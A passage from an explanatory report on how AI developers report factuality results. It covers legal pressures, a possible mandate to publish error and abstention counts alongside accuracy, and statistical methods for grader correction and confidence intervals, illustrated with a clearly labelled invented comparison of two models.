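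Both cases help buyers, but neither would stop a developer from publishing an accuracy-only table, because the authorities alleged that the companies' numbers were false or unsupported. A developer that truthfully reports 24% accuracy on SimpleQA has defined its metric and can produce evidence for it, even if it leaves out a 75% error rate. The FTC can treat a misleading omission as deceptive, so it could still bring a case against such a developer. The case would be easier to bring if the developer had presented the accuracy figure as evidence that its model rarely makes things up.

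European regulators can also use privacy law, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. Noyb, a privacy organisation, has challenged AI companies over false statements of this kind. High average accuracy would probably be a weak defence, since the law protects each person whose data is wrong. The paper also reports that Sweden's data protection authority suggests confidence thresholds as one way to reduce such errors, which in practice means having the model abstain more often.

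A company that deploys a chatbot can also be liable for what it tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discounted fare. If the chatbot had referred him to an employee, the airline would have paid only for a few minutes of that employee's time.

### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Competition alone may not lead developers to report errors and abstentions. When rivals advertise accuracy, a developer whose model abstains more will look worse, even if it makes far fewer errors. Each developer has a reason to wait for the others to publish their error and abstention rates first. A rule that applied to all of them at once would remove the disadvantage of going first.

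For short factual questions, developers can report all three counts with little extra work, because a grader like SimpleQA's already produces them. Separate counts are also easier for a regulator to assess. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that combining metrics makes it harder to see what a developer has chosen to prioritise. ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* recommends machine-readable documentation, which would let regulators compare many models without copying numbers out of charts.

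One serious objection to a mandate is that a law naming a benchmark would soon be out of date. Artificial Analysis, for example, replaced AA-Omniscience's question set within about a year. Legislators would take much longer to replace a test, and in the meantime developers could train their models on similar questions. Scores would then improve without the models becoming more reliable in ordinary use.

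A mandate could also burden small developers. Running the tests is fairly inexpensive, and Kalai and colleagues' experiment cost $2,800. Legal review, checking the grader and repeating the tests after every update would probably cost much more. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group might decide not to release a free model. The AI Act already exempts many open-source models from its documentation duties.

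Li and colleagues object more broadly to relying on accuracy. They argue that the more authoritative a model seems, the more readily people will trust it without checking, and that correct-looking answers can still oversimplify or manipulate. Publishing an error rate wouldn't solve this, and a low one could add to the misplaced trust, especially if it came from questions unlike the user's own. This is a good reason not to treat counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions as proof that a model is safe, but it doesn't justify publishing only one of them.

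A regulator could require any developer that publishes an accuracy figure for a factual test to also publish the numbers of errors and abstentions from the same run. Unlike a rule that names a benchmark, this one wouldn't become outdated when a benchmark did. A small developer would only need to add two numbers to each accuracy figure it published, and would have nothing to do if it published none. Developers could still train for the test, but a model that had learned to guess would have more errors, and one that had learned to decline questions would have more abstentions.

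The narrower rule has a loophole, because a developer with a high error rate could stop publishing factuality results. A regulator could close it by requiring companies above a certain size to publish results from at least one factual test of their choice, though they would then pick tests on which their models did well. Public buyers are in a better position because an agency can write its own questions, keep them secret until the bids are in, and reject any supplier that won't let it count the errors.

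## Writing a factuality table that shows the tradeoff

A developer that already runs a factuality test can publish a much more useful table with little extra work. The first five steps are the minimum for any published accuracy figure. The last three are for high-stakes uses, such as medicine, and for close comparisons between models.

1. Choose the questions, and state how many there are, who wrote them and when. Report unanswerable questions separately.
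2. Print the full prompt, the model version, the test date, the settings and whether the model could search.
3. Grade every response as correct, wrong or an abstention, and note how many abstentions were blocked or cut-off replies.
4. Have people regrade a random sample of responses, and publish how often they disagreed with the grader.
5. Give all three shares with confidence intervals.
6. Repeat the test with an instruction to answer every question.
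7. Repeat it with two or three stated error penalties.
8. Add a risk-coverage curve if each answer has a confidence value.

### Questions and settings

*MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system that research groups can host themselves, presents unanswerable questions well. Its table of coverage and selective risk puts them in separate rows, labeled to show that low coverage is the goal there.

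Step 2 takes almost no effort, but few publishers do it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside testers gave about 17%.

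These details can matter more than the choice of model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten small models and found that one choice in the test setup changed accuracy by up to 47 points, more than switching models did. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) also recommends stating the model version.

Testers who adjust the prompt should use different questions for that than for the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test. With 1,000 questions, that would leave 200 to 300 for the published figures. But the split is a rule of thumb, and a tester who decides on the prompt in advance and doesn't change it can use all 1,000 for the final test.

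### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to use a sample graded by people to correct an AI grader's results. Let *s* be the share of truly wrong responses that the grader marks as wrong, and *f* the share of other responses that it marks as wrong by mistake. Then:

- Corrected error rate = (reported error rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

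If *s* is 95% and *f* is 1%, a reported error rate of 6% becomes 5.3%, and a reported 23% becomes 23.4%.

The sample needs enough wrong responses to estimate *s*. With an error rate near 5%, 300 random responses would contain only about 16 wrong ones, and one missed error would change *s* by about six points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that testers need to justify combining samples from several models, because a grader may treat models differently. Even a small grading bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models.

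### Calculating the intervals

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong results on small tests. If *p* is the measured share, *n* the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

- (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval of zero width when a model makes no errors on the test, as if the model could never make one. In simulated tests with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for this kind of data.

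These intervals account for the chance selection of test questions, but not for grading mistakes or changes in a model's answers between runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, therefore asks for the number of runs as well as the confidence level.

### A complete table for two invented models

Birch and Cedar are invented models, and all of their results are invented too.

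| Setup | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 new, unpublished general-knowledge questions, all answerable |
| Prompt | "Answer in a few words, or say that you don't know." |
| Versions and date | Birch 2.1 and Cedar 4.0, 10 November 2026 |
| Settings | Medium reasoning, no search, safety filters on, one run |
| Grader | A named AI model; two people regraded 300 random responses per model |

| Result, with 95% interval | Birch | Cedar |
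|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720, or 72.0% (69.1–74.7%) | 640, or 64.0% (61.0–66.9%) |
| Wrong | 230, or 23.0% (20.5–25.7%) | 60, or 6.0% (4.7–7.6%) |
| Abstained | 50, or 5.0% (3.8–6.5%) | 300, or 30.0% (27.2–32.9%) |
| Blocked or cut-off replies among the abstentions | 4 | 6 |
| Selective risk | 24.2% (21.6–27.0%) | 8.6% (6.7–10.9%) |

A developer could stop there for an ordinary product. The next table adds the runs for high-stakes uses. Each cell gives the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If the prompt stated a penalty, the cell then gives the score in points per 100 questions.

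| Instruction | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 735 / 265 / 0 | 745 / 255 / 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 715 / 215 / 70, score 50 ± 5 | 700 / 130 / 170, score 57 ± 4 |
| Penalty of 3 | 700 / 190 / 110, score 13 ± 10 | 620 / 50 / 330, score 47 ± 6 |
| Penalty of 9 | 660 / 150 / 190, score −69 ± 22 | 455 / 15 / 530, score 32 ± 8 |

In the run where they had to answer every question, both models also stated a confidence with each answer. With a confidence cutoff that keeps selective risk at 5%, Birch can answer 31% of the questions and Cedar 56%. At 2%, Birch can answer 4% and Cedar 30%.

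#### A hospital and a quiz app

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions about medicines, and decides that one wrong answer cancels out 50 correct ones. It can rule out Birch from the error rate alone. Even under the strictest instruction, Cedar would score (455 − 50 × 15) / 10, or about −30 points per 100 questions, which is worse than having no model. With the 2% cutoff, Cedar would give 294 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and roughly break even. But 6 errors in 300 answers are compatible with a true risk from 0.9% to 4.3%. The hospital shouldn't rely on either model without a pharmacist checking the answers.

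Developers of a quiz app that shows players a model's answers as hints might decide that a wrong hint cancels only a tenth of a correct one. With the ordinary prompt, Birch scores 69.7 points per 100 questions and Cedar 63.4, so Birch looks better. When both models must answer every question, Birch scores 70.9 and Cedar 72.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The developers can therefore choose the cheaper model and prompt it to answer every question.

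### How a fuller table can still mislead

| Practice | Effect on the figures | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining on everything hard | Very low error rate | High abstention rate, and many more correct answers when the model has to guess |
| Choosing easy questions | High accuracy and few errors | A much weaker model does almost as well |
| Training on the test's wording | Better scores on that test | Worse scores with new questions or a reworded prompt |
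| Dropping refused questions | Higher accuracy | The three counts don't add up to the number of questions asked |
| Comparing models at different settings | One model gets an advantage | The setup entries differ |

Cedar's developer could raise its reported accuracy from 64% to 91% by dropping the 300 abstentions from the total. A reader could spot this only if the table stated that the test had 1,000 questions.

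A developer can reveal easy questions by including an older model whose results on other tests are public. Training on the test is harder to detect because the published table may look normal. Rewording the questions can help reveal it, as Moon's test of a trained model showed, and so can using new questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that interpret images.

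Outsiders can also repeat a developer's test, but they rarely do. Reuel and colleagues found that 98% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Differences in setup could explain many of these disagreements, so a disagreement alone doesn't show that a developer has cheated. Publishing the grade for every question would make disagreements easier to investigate, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared file format that can hold results for each question.

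### A buyer's own test with 200 questions

A buyer can check a published table against its own needs in a few days:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from those that users have actually asked, and remove personal details.
2. Have someone who knows the subject write the answers before seeing any model's responses.
3. Run each model with the prompt, search tools and settings that the product will use.
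4. Hide the models' names, and have a person grade every response as correct, wrong or an abstention.
5. Put a price on each error, and calculate each model's value.

Two hundred questions are enough to tell a bad model from a good one, but not to prove that a model is very safe.

| Wrong answers out of 200 | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–1.9% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.8–5.0% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.7–9.0% |
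| 20 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% |
| 50 | 25% | 19.5–31.4% |

For accuracy or abstention rates near 50%, the margin is about seven points either way.

The buyer can compare two models' error rates using only the questions that exactly one model answered incorrectly. If the first model was wrong on 15 of these and the second on 5, equally error-prone models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time, so the buyer shouldn't conclude from such a split that one model is more error-prone.

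Many product teams don't test this systematically. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Their testing ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised evaluation. Some teams collected results but couldn't use them to improve the product, because they didn't know whether the prompt, the search system or the model had caused a failure. A buyer should therefore keep every response and the documents the model found, and sort the errors by cause.

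### Whether people read and use model cards

Many developers leave out the model card sections that a careful buyer would need most. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, using data from October 2022.

| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
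| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |

In a smaller, more recent sample, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards, although the cards rarely described limitations in depth. The two studies used different samples and counting methods, so the higher figure doesn't show how much reporting has improved.

Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, as an experiment. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, while downloads of similar models without new cards didn't change significantly. The new cards made no clear difference for the other 26, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. More downloads would show only that cards attract users, not that they help users choose the right model.

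Interviews suggest that many people choose models without studying documents or scores. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox* (2026). Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and five knew little or nothing about leaderboards. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one interviewee questioned how many people would read a whole card in advance while on the job.

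In *From Values to Benchmarks*, a City of Amsterdam study, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people involved in choosing the city's models. Many couldn't tell what a benchmark score meant for their work. They said raw scores would make them more likely to pick the highest-scoring model. The city's advisers considered it acceptable for a model not to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. Amsterdam's public overview therefore rates factuality and honesty separately, each on a five-point scale.

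Doubts about whether model cards are useful have already affected policy. Makers of certified health record software in the United States had to provide a card for predictive AI tools. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this card to a nutrition label. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the responsible agency proposed dropping the requirement partly because nobody had shown that it was clinically useful. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agency finalised the change in October.

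#### Labels with two or more numbers

There is better evidence that people can use a short table that shows good and bad outcomes side by side. The Drug Facts Box lists a medicine's benefits and harms as numbers on one page. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* cites randomised trials in which people given the box understood the medicine better and made more informed choices than people given standard information.

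The evidence for these boxes has gaps. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information found only two small trials of them. Both were positive, but the guideline made no clear recommendation. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most studies compared the boxes with material that had different content, so the benefit may not have come from the table format. This criticism matters less for model cards, because adding an error rate changes the content as well as the format.

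A short table also suits readers with little time. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report in a study of 235 participants. The AI developers among them gave the card a usability score of 67 and the report 59. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. A developer can serve both kinds of reader by putting the three shares first and the setup, extra runs and curve after them.

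### Choosing a headline

Developers may object that buyers want one number and will ignore the rest. There are three reasonable candidates for a headline, although the first is really a pair of numbers:

| Headline | Birch | Cedar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with error rate | 72% right, 23% wrong | 64% right, 6% wrong | Doesn't always produce a ranking |
| Value at a penalty of 3 | 13 points | 47 points | Suits only buyers with a similar penalty |
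| Coverage at 5% selective risk | 31% | 56% | Needs confidence values and a large test |

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), which studies models that answer questions about images, uses the term "effective reliability" for a model's value at a stated penalty. A tester can calculate it for any model, including one that never abstains, and it gives the buyer a single ranking. But the hospital, whose penalty is 50, would see a score of 47 for Cedar and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe to use.

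Coverage at a fixed selective risk is easy to understand because it gives the share of questions a model can answer at an acceptable error rate. However, the confidence cutoff chosen to meet that rate may not meet it on new questions, as *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) notes. The figure can also depend on very few answers. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model reached a risk of 1.9% by answering 52 of 300 questions and getting one wrong. The 95% interval for the true risk runs from 0.3% to about 10%.

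Reporting accuracy with the error rate is the best choice for a general model card because it requires no confidence values or assumptions about the buyer's costs. Publishing two figures also lets readers check a publisher's claims about its own results. For one model in *MuninAI*, the added software cut selective risk from 52% to 10% and coverage from 84% to 63%. The paper describes this as answering a third fewer questions, but the coverage figures show a drop of about a quarter.

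A buyer who still wants one number can calculate each model's value using their own penalty. A leaderboard could let each visitor enter a penalty and then sort the models by value. Birch would rank first at a penalty of 0.1, and Cedar would at 3.
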